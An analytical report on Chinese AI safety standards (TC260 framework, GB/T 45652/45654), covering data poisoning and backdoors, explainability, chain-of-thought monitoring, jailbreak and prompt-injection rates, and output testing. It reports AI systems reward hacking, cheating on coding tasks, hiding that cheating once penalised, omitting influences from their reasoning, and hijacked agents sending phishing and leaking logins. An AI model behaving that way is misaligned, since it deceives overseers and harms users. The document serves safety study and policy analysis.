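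How well sampling can catch poisoning depends heavily on how many documents an attack needs. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger training sets harder to poison. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that grew with the size of the model. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. The attack didn't work reliably with 100 such documents, but with 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team found the same pattern in smaller experiments on fine-tuning.

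The main experiment tested a harmless effect, chosen partly because it is easy to measure. The poisoned model wrote gibberish when given the trigger, which is a nuisance but of little use to an attacker. The result may not extend to models much larger than 13 billion parameters. It also doesn't establish how many documents an attacker would need to make a model write insecure code or drop its refusals, which is probably harder and could take more than 250. The finding matters for the Chinese checks because the number of documents needed stayed about the same as the training data grew. If that holds for worse behaviour, the poisoned share of a large collection can be minute.

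### Why sampling misses planted documents

If 250 documents in a collection of one billion are poisoned, a random sample of 4,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including at least one of them. The sample would have to be far larger to make the search worthwhile.

| Documents drawn at random | Chance of at least one poisoned document |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 22% |
| 2.8 million | 50% |
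| 12 million | 95% |
| 100 million | Practically certain |

At one minute per document, people would need about 200,000 hours to read 12 million documents. They would also have to recognise a poisoned document, which could look like any other odd web page. The software scan in GB/T 45654 covers at least a tenth of the data, or 100 million documents in this case, and would include about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents. But it checks for listed kinds of unlawful content, which do not include a strange phrase paired with gibberish. Even if the scan flagged all 25, the collection would pass, because a 98% pass rate allows 20 million bad documents in a billion.

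A larger sample doesn't solve this, because the standard tests whether the overall rate of bad content is low. That test suits material whose harm grows with its quantity, such as propaganda or pornography. But a backdoor needs only a few documents, so the rate of poisoned documents has to be close to zero to be safe.

A developer could instead search the whole collection for signs of planted text. Software that scores how natural a text is would easily spot the gibberish in the 2025 experiment. A patient attacker would write fluent documents, so the developer would have to look for the trigger itself, a rare phrase that appears in a few hundred places with similar text after it. Many harmless phrases on the web fit that pattern, such as product names, forum signatures and legal notices, so the search would flag a long list of them.

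TC260's GB/T 45652 recommends that providers test for poisoned data and repair or filter out what they find, but makes this optional in the assessment. Assessors who include it check the system logs for evidence that the provider identified poisoned data. The item may be optional because no dependable test was available. After the release of version 3.0, Wang Zhiwei called for routine professional testing for contaminated data and backdoors, which fits that explanation.

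### Provenance records and backdoor detection

Provenance records show where each piece of training data came from. GB/T 45652 requires every sample from a website to carry its web address, and every sample from an outside dataset to carry the names of the dataset and the organisation. Each training batch must also have an identifier. An assessor draws at least 1,000 samples from each type of source and checks that the records are there. These requirements are specific enough for a company to follow and an outsider to test, and they address the risk of unclear data origin identified in version 3.0.

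Once someone has found a poisoned document, the developer can use the records to pull everything else from the same source and work out which batches it reached, but the records don't reveal poison by themselves. They also don't show whether a page has changed since its address was listed. An attacker can buy a lapsed domain and put new text at an old address. A developer who downloads the pages on a published list a year later would then collect the attacker's version, and the record would look correct. The developer could detect the switch if whoever compiled the list had also published a cryptographic hash of each original page, which is a short code that changes if the text does. GB/T 45652 leaves room for extra information of this kind but doesn't call for it.

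The other approach is to examine the trained model. Under GB/T 45654, providers must check regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by fine-tuning the model or making it unlearn the behaviour. The assessor only reads the technical plan and the records of the checks, so a company with a weak detector would pass if its paperwork were in order.

Backdoors are hard to detect because the trigger could be almost anything. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are a million billion possible triggers of three tokens, and trying a million of them every second would take more than 30 years. Researchers therefore look for unusual patterns in the model's internal activity, or start from a suspicious output and search for the inputs that produce it. The second method is much easier when they already know which output to look for. The suggested repair is also doubtful. In 2024,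 Anthropic researchers reported that standard safety training, including fine-tuning, often failed to remove backdoors they had deliberately planted in models, and that one method made the models better at hiding the behaviour.

Companies that build on someone else's model depend most on detection because they have no provenance records for the original training data. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology notes that they can do little about flaws in the underlying model beyond adding outside knowledge bases and guardrails. Poisoning can also happen after training. In version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 extends its description of the risk to knowledge bases, web sources and the stored memory of AI agents, which a check of the training data would not cover.

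An assessor could test a backdoor detector the same way as a data filter, by planting cases of her own. She could train several small models, put a harmless backdoor in some of them, and ask the company which ones she had tampered with. But she can only plant the kinds of trigger she has thought of, and a detector that finds backdoors triggered by a rare phrase may miss one triggered by a date or a topic.

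## Explaining how a model reaches its outputs

A developer who could read what happens inside a model would have a better way to look for backdoors than guessing at triggers. The first technical measure in version 1.0 of the framework, clause 4.1.1(a), addresses this kind of understanding. TC260 (2024) wants the explainability and predictability of AI to be "constantly improved", so as to give a "clear explanation" of a system's "internal structure, reasoning logic, technical interfaces, and output results", with the explanation "accurately reflecting the process by which AI systems produce outcomes."

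TC260 itself chose the word "explanation" in its English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The Chinese word, 说明, also means a description, as in a product manual, so a Chinese engineer could read most of the clause as a call for good documentation. The last part, on reflecting the process accurately, is much harder to read that way.

Explainability stayed in the framework after 1.0. Geopolitechs lists it among the technical steps in 2.0, alongside adversarial training, watermarking and kill switches. TC260 describes the risk of poor explainability more cautiously in 3.0. Version 1.0 said that a "black-box or grey-box inference process" made outputs impossible to predict or trace, while 3.0 says that opaque reasoning may make them hard to predict and attribute. The risk has also moved from first to fifth in the catalogue, behind made-up answers, unreliable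 safety mechanisms, injection attacks and models that depart from expected behaviour. In both versions, TC260 is concerned about the risk because people need to correct faults quickly and establish who is responsible when a system fails.

The wording of 1.0 combines four tasks: documenting a system, explaining one decision, reading a model's internal computation, and reading the reasoning that it writes out. They need different tools, and a developer can do one well and another badly. Other regulators separate at least some of them. The ICO's *Task 3*, part of the UK data protection regulator's guidance on explaining AI decisions, treats an account of a system's rationale as a separate type of explanation. Giving this account requires looking "under the hood", which the regulator warns is complex.

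### Documents and interfaces

"Technical interfaces" are the easiest part of the clause. An interface is the set of commands through which other software uses a model, and developers already have to document it so that others can build on the model. An auditor can check the documentation by sending requests and comparing the replies with the documented behavior.

Documentation can also cover a model's size, design, training data, intended uses and known weaknesses. This partly overlaps with clause 4.1.3(a) of 1.0, which separately calls for disclosure of principles, capacities, application scenarios and safety risks. Chinese companies already disclose some of this information. Since 2022, services whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to file details of those algorithms with the CAC. TC260's basic requirements of February 2024 also call on providers of generative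 AI to publish their service's limitations and a summary of the models and algorithms it uses.

Full documentation still leaves most of a model's "reasoning logic" unexplained. Releasing an open-weight model discloses its internal structure as completely as possible, since anyone can inspect every parameter. But the parameters are billions of numbers that no programmer chose, and nobody can tell by looking at them why the model recommended one medicine over another.

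### Explaining one decision

People affected by a decision usually want an explanation of their own case. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, gives them a right to one when an automated decision has a major effect on their interests. The European Union's AI Act gives a similar right for some high-risk systems, but it covers only the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

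For a model with a few dozen inputs, such as one that scores loan applications, analysts can measure how much each input contributed to an output. Suppose a model puts an average applicant's risk of default at 10%. It raises the estimate to 30% given only one applicant's debts, to 15% given only the age of her bank account, and to 45% given both. The debts add 20 points if the analyst includes them first and 30 if he includes them second, so he credits them with the average, 25. The account age adds 5 or 15 points, so it gets 10. The two credits add up to the full rise of 35 points. These credits are called Shapley values, after a way of dividing joint gains that analysts borrowed from game theory.

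The exact calculation requires the model's output for every combination of inputs, which is about a million combinations for 20 inputs, so software approximates it by sampling. Sampling works less well for a chatbot with a thousand-word prompt, because the meaning of a word depends on its neighbours and a prompt with half its words missing no longer makes sense.

Analysts can test such an explanation by changing the inputs that supposedly mattered and running the model again. If a bank tells an applicant that lower debts would have got her the loan, an auditor can lower the debts and check whether the model approves it. Some popular methods do badly on similar tests. In 2018, researchers at Google and Berkeley scrambled an image classifier's parameters to test tools meant to highlight the parts of a picture it relied on. Some of the tools still highlighted much the same parts, so their output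 had little to do with what the model had learned.

A dishonest company could also fool the auditor's tools. Researchers showed in 2020 that a classifier could decide cases on race alone without appearing biased under two of the most widely used explanation methods. Those methods test a model on many altered inputs, which look slightly unnatural. The classifier detected these inputs and applied a harmless rule to them, while still deciding real cases on race. Auditors can reduce this risk by testing with real cases that the company can't distinguish from ordinary traffic.

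Zhang Runchi, Yue Zhonggang and colleagues (2026), in *数字金融场景中人工智能模型可解释性风险的特征与治理研究*, name four main causes of explainability risk in digital finance: complex algorithms, hidden bias in the data, a mismatch between what the modeller optimises and what the regulator wants explained, and model updates that invalidate earlier explanations. Because of the last, a bank that retrains its scoring model every month would have to repeat its checks every month. Zhang and colleagues also propose measuring transparency as a quantity, which version 1.0 of the Framework does not do.

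### Reading the computation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a neural network's internal activity to work out what it computes. A single artificial neuron, the obvious unit to study, usually responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons means little to a reader.

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method called circuit tracing that avoids this problem, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They trained a substitute for part of the network, made of many more units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas or a request for a capital city. For each prompt, the researchers ran the substitute, added a correction for its errors, and drew a graph of how the active features influenced each other and the next word. They then reduced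 the graph to the strongest influences and labelled the features by hand.

A graph like this is a hypothesis about the original model because the researchers drew it from a substitute, so they tested it on the original. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed Dallas features leading to Texas features, which led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, it answered "Sacramento". This is the kind of evidence needed to show that an explanation is "accurately reflecting the process", because the graph predicted the effect of a change that nobody had made before.

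The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The method also did not explain how the model decides which earlier words to attend to, and a person needed a few hours to interpret the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours each, an auditor would spend 3,000 hours on 1,000 short prompts and get about 250 useful explanations. Better tools will surely reduce the time, but the systems are changing too, and the record of one long task by an agent can run to many thousands of words.

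A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect one condition, for example that the model is about to misbehave. In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested simple probes on models in which they had planted backdoors. The probes distinguished triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly, even though the researchers had not used the trigger to train them. This is encouraging for the backdoor problem, but the researchers cautioned that a backdoor that arises in some other way may not leave such a clear trace. A probe can warn of a problem but does not explain it, so it would not help an engineer who has to write an explanation under the clause.

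To test whether these methods help an outsider, Anthropic staged an audit in 2025. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective: exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions as a customer would, did not. One exercise with four teams is limited evidence, and the successful teams relied heavily on searching the training data as well as on interpretability. But it suggests that a regulator who wants accurate accounts of a model will need more access than companies normally give.

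### Reading the reasoning that a model writes out

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like the "reasoning logic" that TC260 wants explained, and it requires almost nothing extra from the developer. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that makes the R1 model, shows users the full chain of thought, while several American companies show a summary.

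A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match the computation that produced it. Circuit tracing showed that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path in the model estimated the rough size of the answer and another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add in some other way.

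In 2025, Anthropic measured the gap more systematically in its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in DeepSeek R1. The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it or a note implying that the user had obtained the answer key improperly. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. They corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

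| Result | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the hint, all types | 25% | 39% |
| Reasoning mentioned the hint, troubling types only | 20% | 29% |
| Average length when it mentioned the hint | 1,439 tokens | 4,737 tokens |
| Average length when it did not | 2,064 tokens | 6,003 tokens |

A safety team would most want to know about the troubling types of hint, such as the stolen answer key. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to be brief. Some of the reasoning that omitted the hint gave an elaborate argument for the wrong answer. Both models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

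These results are weaker evidence against monitoring than they seem, because a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. A supervisor may therefore lose little when the model doesn't mention the hint. In August 2025, METR repeated the test with hints that a model could use only by working through several steps, and the models nearly always wrote the steps out. A dangerous plan is likely to be more like these complicated hints, because it takes a lot of working out. Written reasoning may therefore be a good place to look for serious misbehaviour, even if it is a poor explanation of why a model gave a particular answer.

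In March 2025, OpenAI researchers monitored a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A second model that read the first one's reasoning caught about 95% of the cheating, compared with about 60% for one that saw only its actions. When the researchers penalised the first model for thinking about cheating, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

This could matter for Chinese developers in particular. They must keep unlawful content out of what their services generate, so a provider that shows users the chain of thought has a reason to train that text to exclude it too. If the effect OpenAI found also holds for political or other banned content, this training would make the reasoning more presentable but less informative. A provider could avoid the problem by leaving the raw reasoning untrained, keeping it for its safety team, and showing users a filtered version.

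The usefulness of written reasoning for monitoring also differs between generations of models. In December 2025, OpenAI published a set of 13 tests of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning, and found that reading the reasoning worked much better than watching actions and answers alone. In September 2026, it reported that the reasoning of its newest model had become harder to monitor. A company that had relied on such monitoring for an older model would have to test it again from the start on the newer one.

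A model may also be unable to put some things into words, however honest its training makes it. Anthropic tested this in October 2025 by inserting the internal pattern for a concept into a model while it was running and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. Its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, named the concept correctly only about 20% of the time. In July 2026 the company studied verbalizable representations, the internal states that a model can report. If much of a model's computation lies outside those states, training it to be more honest won't by itself make its written reasoning a full explanation.

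### A direction or a threshold

In this clause, TC260 lists four things to explain but doesn't specify a method or a reader, and a loan applicant, a safety engineer and a regulator need different explanations of the same system. Developers routinely document interfaces and structure, and for small models with few inputs an analyst can explain single decisions fairly well. The clause also requires explanations to be clear and to reflect the process accurately. No developer has a method that does both for most of a large language model's outputs, so no one can fully meet the clause for these models if it is taken literally. A model's written reasoning is clear but often leaves out what influenced the answer. Circuit tracing reflects the process more closely, but it succeeded on only a quarter of short prompts, and then only in part.

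TC260 wrote that explainability should be "constantly improved" but didn't make it a condition for release, so developers can comply before their models are fully explainable. TC260 probably intended this, since the same version of the framework lists poor explainability as an inherent risk of deep learning. Asking for steady improvement is also sensible, because the industry might otherwise spend nothing on the problem.

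Under that reading, almost any company complies, because publishing a better manual than last year's or funding a single research paper counts as an improvement. Outsiders have no baseline for measuring progress and no way to tell a real gain from a cosmetic one.

TC260 could make such a direction testable by choosing a measure, such as the share of switched answers in which the reasoning mentions the hint, and having developers report it for each new model. The sample would need to be fairly large. If an old model mentioned the hint in 25% of 400 switched answers and a new one in 20% of 400, the drop could easily be due to chance, but with 2,000 switched answers each it almost certainly wouldn't be. The auditor would have to write her own hints and keep them secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model to mention the known hints without changing anything else.

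On that reading, "constantly improved" would be quite demanding. A developer whose new model was harder to monitor than the last would not meet it, even if the model was very capable and well documented. OpenAI's September report describes such a decline, which the company found because it had a measure for comparing the two models.

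## Making models robust and checking their outputs

Developers can test a model's outputs and correct errors even when they can't explain how the model produced them. In four clauses of version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 asks developers to enhance robustness (4.1.1(b)), protect a running model from interference and tampering (4.2.1(a)), identify "unexpected, untruthful, and inaccurate outputs via technological means" (4.2.3(a)), and filter training data and verify outputs to prevent discrimination (4.2.4(a)). None of these clauses sets a required level of robustness, accuracy or fairness. The closest Chinese source of numerical requirements is GB/T 45654, the national standard for generative AI services, which also contains the pass marks for training data. It covers the subjects of the four clauses unevenly.

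| Clause in 1.0 | Nearest check in GB/T 45654 | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Enhance robustness | Assessor reads the plans and logs for detecting malicious input | None |
| Prevent tampering during operation | Assessor checks that training and the live service run in separate environments | Physical or logical separation |
| Identify untruthful outputs | Assessor reads the technical plan for improving accuracy | None of its own |
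| Verify outputs against discrimination | Questions on nine kinds of discrimination, within a wider content test | 90% of all answers clean |

### Attacks through the input

Risk 3.1.1(f) in version 1.0 is adversarial attack, in which someone designs an input to mislead a model. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Similarly, users can sometimes get a chatbot to give an answer it would normally refuse. In chapter 4 of 1.0, TC260 names no method against either kind of attack. It gives only the goal in the robustness clause, and in the clause on "interfered" models, which might cover hostile prompts, it asks for "a security protection mechanism" without naming one.

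Version 2.0 does name a method, adversarial training, which Geopolitechs lists among its technical steps. The developer searches for inputs that fool the current model, trains the model to respond correctly to them, and repeats the process with the improved model. In mathematical terms, the developer looks for parameters θ that keep errors low even when an attacker picks the worst change δ from a permitted set S:

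$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here x is an input, y the right answer, and L the size of the model's error. In 2017, researchers at MIT tested adversarial training on small photographs of ten kinds of object, where the attacker could change the brightness of each pixel by about 3% of its range. An ordinary model classified 95% of untouched photographs correctly but only about 4% under attack. The adversarially trained model did much better under attack, classifying 46% correctly, but its accuracy on untouched photographs was lower, at 87%.

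These results don't apply directly to language models. For photographs, researchers could define S exactly, but nobody has a comparable definition for text, because a person can phrase the same harmful request in an unlimited number of ways. Developers can train a chatbot only on attacks that people have thought of or software has found.

TC260 describes the risk more fully in version 3.0. Risk 2.1.1(c) covers both adversarial samples and malicious instructions inserted into a model's input, and weak robustness remains a separate risk under algorithms. A new entry on embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) adds interference with sensors and ordinary hazards such as sudden changes of light. Version 2.0 names adversarial training, but the current version may not include it. CCTV News describes the technical side of 3.0 only in general terms, as building capacity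 for safety testing, content identification and traceability.

Chinese researchers are also unsure how to measure robustness outside the laboratory. *工程系统深度神经网络鲁棒性：前沿与展望* (Jin Long, Chen Liangming et al., 2026) describes a "robustness gap" between what neural networks can withstand and what engineering systems such as power grids need, and calls it one of the main obstacles to using AI in those systems. *人工智能韧性研究现状及展望* (Li Mohan, Xu Yixiao et al., 2026) treats robustness as one of four parts of resilience, together with defence, recovery and the ability to improve after an attack. It finds that current evaluations lack realistic scenarios and that the field has neglected large models. Without realistic tests, an operator could follow the clause on robustness and still know little about how the system would behave in a crisis.

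### Tampering with a running model

Protecting a model against tampering is easier. An operator can compute a cryptographic hash of the model's parameters at release, then recompute it whenever a server loads the model and refuse to start if the two differ. The operator can also limit who may replace the files and log every change. An auditor could test these measures without understanding how the model works, by altering one parameter on a test server and checking whether the system detects the change.

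GB/T 45654 requires providers to separate the environment where they train a model from the one where it serves users, either on different machines or through controls such as separate virtual networks. An assessor can verify this, but a separated system may still load an altered file.

A matching hash confirms that nobody has changed the parameters since release, but it doesn't show that they were sound when released. It also can't detect hostile instructions in a web page that the model reads, or changes to an agent's stored memory, because these corrupt the outputs without changing the parameters. If "interfered" covers such cases, meeting the clause requires the same defences as the clause on robustness.

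### The Chinese test of generated content

The standard's test of model outputs is much more detailed. Under GB/T 45654 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), the assessor prepares three banks of questions. One probes for harmful answers, one contains questions the model should refuse, and one contains questions it should answer. The assessor then draws a random sample from each.

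| Question bank | Minimum size | Coverage | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 2,000 | All 31 listed risks | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers clean in each |
| Should refuse | 500 | The 17 risks on "socialist core values" and discrimination | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Should answer | 500 | Topics such as China's political system, history and culture, and gender, age and health | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

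The banks must cover every language the service supports and every type of output, such as text, images and video. The assessor updates them at least once a month. The 90% pass mark for clean answers is in the standard's main text, and the two refusal marks are in its annex of reference methods.

The limit on wrongful refusals is one of the best features of the test. A company could do well on the first two samples by training its model to refuse anything that sounded sensitive, but the model would then fail on the third. In version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 similarly criticises the safety mechanisms of closed models for judging context poorly. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system and its "heroic martyrs", so a Chinese chatbot also can't pass by refusing every question about politics, although the standard doesn't require it to give more than one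 side.

The test questions are meant to draw out harmful content, so the 90% mark doesn't imply that one answer in ten to ordinary users may be harmful. The standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any other processing. The 90% therefore applies to the model without its output filter, and the service as a whole may do better. But the test provides no evidence about the filter, which often matters most when someone attacks the service.

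The samples are large enough to estimate the average. A model that gave harmful answers to 12% of the questions would pass a sample of 1,000 only about 3% of the time. But a model can pass while failing every question on one risk. The bank needs only 50 questions on each of the 17 risks, which is 2.5% of a bank of 2,000. The bank of questions to refuse needs only 20 on each, or 4% of 500. A model that always answered requests to promote terrorism but did everything else perfectly would pass the first test easily and usually pass the second.

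The 31 risks do not match well with the dangers that TC260 stresses in the framework. They include no category for help with cyberattacks or with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. An assessor could place such questions under terrorism or national security, but the minimum numbers don't require it. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the 2024 draft, says in its introduction that the standard focuses mainly on content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. A pass is therefore fairly good evidence that a model avoids such content when asked directly, but much weaker evidence that it refuses to help with weapons.

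Companies can also train their models to pass the test. The standard suggests that providers build a bank of questions that cause their model to produce risky outputs, use it to improve the model, and test again. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the clauses don't require providers to keep the questions they train on separate from those an assessor will use. If the two sets overlap, a high score may mean only that the model has memorised the right responses.

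### Testers who adapt

GB/T 45654 requires providers to monitor inputs for injection and adversarial attacks, but the assessor checks this only by reading documents and logs, and nobody has to attack the model. A red-teamer does attack it, choosing each attempt in response to the last refusal, as a real attacker would. The Chinese assessor measures how often the model fails on a set list of questions, while the red-teamer tries to find out whether it can be made to fail at all and how much work that takes.

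In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities attacked 12 published defences, using methods adjusted to each one. The inventors of most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks. More than 90% of the new attacks succeeded against most of the defences. The earlier reports may have been accurate for the fixed attacks the inventors had tried, but those attacks were a poor guide to what a determined opponent could do.

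A user can get past a high refusal rate just by trying repeatedly. If a model refuses each harmful request 95% of the time, which would just pass the Chinese test, and each try is independent, the chance that it refuses fifty tries in a row is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The user therefore has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Refusal rate per try | Success within 10 tries | Within 50 tries | Within 500 tries |
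|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 92% | Almost certain |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

To keep the chance that any of fifty tries succeeds below 5%, a model would have to refuse about 99.9% of the time. A sample of 300 questions can't establish a rate that high, because a model with a true refusal rate of only 99% would still refuse all 300 about one time in twenty.

Real attempts are not independent, so the table can be wrong in either direction. Persistence helps less than the table implies if a model refuses a particular request every time, but it can help more if the user learns from each refusal. In November 2025, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a test by the security company Gray Swan, which measures whether hostile instructions in the material an AI agent reads can divert it from its task. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt,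 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. That calculation is close for ten attempts but much too high for a hundred, presumably because some scenarios were far harder than others.

A provider can also limit the number of attempts. GB/T 45654 requires it to detect unlawful input and suspend users who, for example, enter such input many times in a row or exceed a daily number. The provider chooses the number. If it suspended an account after five attempts, the chance of success in the example would fall from 92% to about 23%. But the provider has to notice the attempts, and a user with ten accounts would again have fifty. The rule can't work when someone runs a downloaded model, because no provider is monitoring the input.

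Developers can also add a second check, such as a filter that reads the model's answers. If the model and the filter each missed 5% of harmful requests and their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.25% would get past both, and someone who tried fifty times would have about a 12% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice their mistakes are often related, because a request that disguises its purpose well enough to fool one may also fool the other. Developers are adopting this layered approach, which the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence in depth. The report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counts safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release as separate layers.

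According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the EU's code for the most capable models analyse risks with methods that include adversarial testing, and use measures such as filtering, refusal training and phased access. They then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, as in METR's example framework. The Chinese standard lacks adversarial testing, but it gives companies much less freedom over what counts as passing. A rule that combined a fixed minimum for plain questions with a required period of attack by outside experts would be stronger than either.

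### What safeguard evaluations have found

The most direct comparison of Chinese and American models came from the US government. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, evaluated three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). The 19 benchmarks covered performance, security and other areas. When the evaluators used a common method of bypassing refusals, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

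CAISI also tested whether hostile instructions could hijack agents built on the models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

These gaps are too large to be statistical noise, but they need careful interpretation. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and the commerce secretary announced the results claiming that American AI "dominates", so its choice of comparisons was not politically neutral. Part of the gap may also come from filters, which a company can put around a model it hosts but which a model downloaded from the internet lacks. The 94% figure is for one method of attack, and an attacker who adapted to the American models might well have got them to answer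 more than 8% of the requests.

The result doesn't contradict the Chinese test in GB/T 45654, a standard that DeepSeek helped draft. The test measures only how often a model refuses plainly worded questions, and a model could refuse 95% of those while answering nearly all of them under attack.

The UK AI Security Institute reports how long its experts need to defeat a model's safeguards, which is a better measure when testers adapt their attacks. The experts look for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets round the safeguards for a whole range of harmful requests. In December 2025, the institute compared two models released six months apart on requests about biological misuse. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. The institute had found weaknesses in every system it tested.

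Seven hours of expert work would stop most casual users, but a capable group could easily spend that long. The figure also depends on the experts. These professionals might be much faster than a newcomer, or slower than someone who already knew of a weakness in that model. Safeguards also improved unevenly, since companies had put most effort into biology. Still, an advantage of this measure over a refusal rate is that a regulator could require a model to withstand a stated number of expert hours, and an auditor could spend those hours testing it and record the result.

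In early 2025, Anthropic trained classifiers to filter what users sent and what its model answered. On 10,000 artificial attack prompts, the classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but increased the computing power needed by nearly 24%. The company then invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Over about 3,700 hours of attempts, four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

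The attackers' 4.4% success rate is close to the 5% failure rate that the Chinese refusal test allows, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's prompts tried to get round the safeguards, while the Chinese questions can be direct requests. The public trial was the harder test, and people eventually got past the safeguards, though this took them far more work than an unprotected model would have.

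How well defences work depends on the setting as well as the model. In February 2026, Anthropic reported how often hostile instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded in 17.8% of cases with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted programming environment, no attack succeeded. A single robustness score would not show this difference, which supports the kind of testing that Li Yangchun wants in China. According to CCTV News, he described adjusting the content, scope and scenarios of tests as the technology changes, with regular assessments and emergency tests throughout.

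Safeguard results also go out of date quickly. DeepSeek has since released V4, and OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced the flagship models that CAISI tested, so neither the 94% nor the 8% describes current products. In late 2025, *Second key update*, an Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notice about the international report, said that safeguards against misuse had improved but remained fragile against sophisticated attacks and complex tasks. It also said that outsiders found it difficult to verify the safety commitments in companies' published frameworks. In January 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology similarly described AI defences as still exploratory and testing as increasingly difficult.

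### Untruthful outputs

Language models produce hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. In version 3.0, TC260 lists this risk first in its catalogue and accepts that statistical judgements can't be absolutely reliable. The clause in 1.0 on identifying untruthful outputs therefore can't sensibly require a model to make no mistakes. It doesn't set an acceptable number either, but refers to "laws and regulations". The Interim Measures for generative AI call on providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, but don't set an acceptable error rate.

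Developers usually measure hallucination with questions that have short, known answers. OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 of them, and Alibaba researchers published a Chinese counterpart with 3,000. The grader marks each response as correct, wrong or declined, and how models rank can depend on which of these is counted. In September 2025, OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its models. One answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. The other answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. The first model gave slightly more correct answers but nearly three times as many wrong ones. A regulator who wanted fewer hallucinations would have to measure the share of wrong answers and accept more refusals.

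GB/T 45654 takes neither approach. Providers must use technical measures to improve accuracy, and the assessor confirms that the technical plan includes such measures. The standard's 31 risks include grossly inaccurate content and unhelpful content, in a group for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical or financial information. But only 20 questions on each are required, which is 2% of a 2,000-question bank, so a medical chatbot could get all 40 wrong and still reach the 90% needed to pass.

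Finding an untruthful answer while a service is running is harder, because the software has no correct answer to compare it with. In 2024, researchers at Oxford published a method that doesn't need one. They asked a model the same question several times, grouped the answers by meaning, and scored how widely the answers were spread across the groups. The score was zero if ten answers all named the same city, and high if five named one city and five another, in which case the model was probably guessing. Given one wrong answer and one right one, the method scored the wrong one higher about 79% of the time. It can't catch an error that the model makes consistently, such as a falsehood it learned from its training data, and generating the repeated answers takes extra computing power.

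In September 2026, the Chinese company Ant Group's AI security laboratory released SingProbe, a tool that needs less computation. 智东西's *蚂蚁开源大模型安全内生护栏SingProbe Infra，已适配29个主流开源模型* (2026) describes it as a safety sensor inside the model. Like the probes that Anthropic tested on backdoors, it reads information that the model has already computed. While the model writes, SingProbe scores the user's intent, the safety of the answer and the risk of hallucination, so the application can issue a warning, stop the answer or start again before the answer is finished. Ant's team measured less than 0.5% extra computation during writing on one of its own models, and has adapted the tool to 29 open models, including versions of DeepSeek and Qwen.

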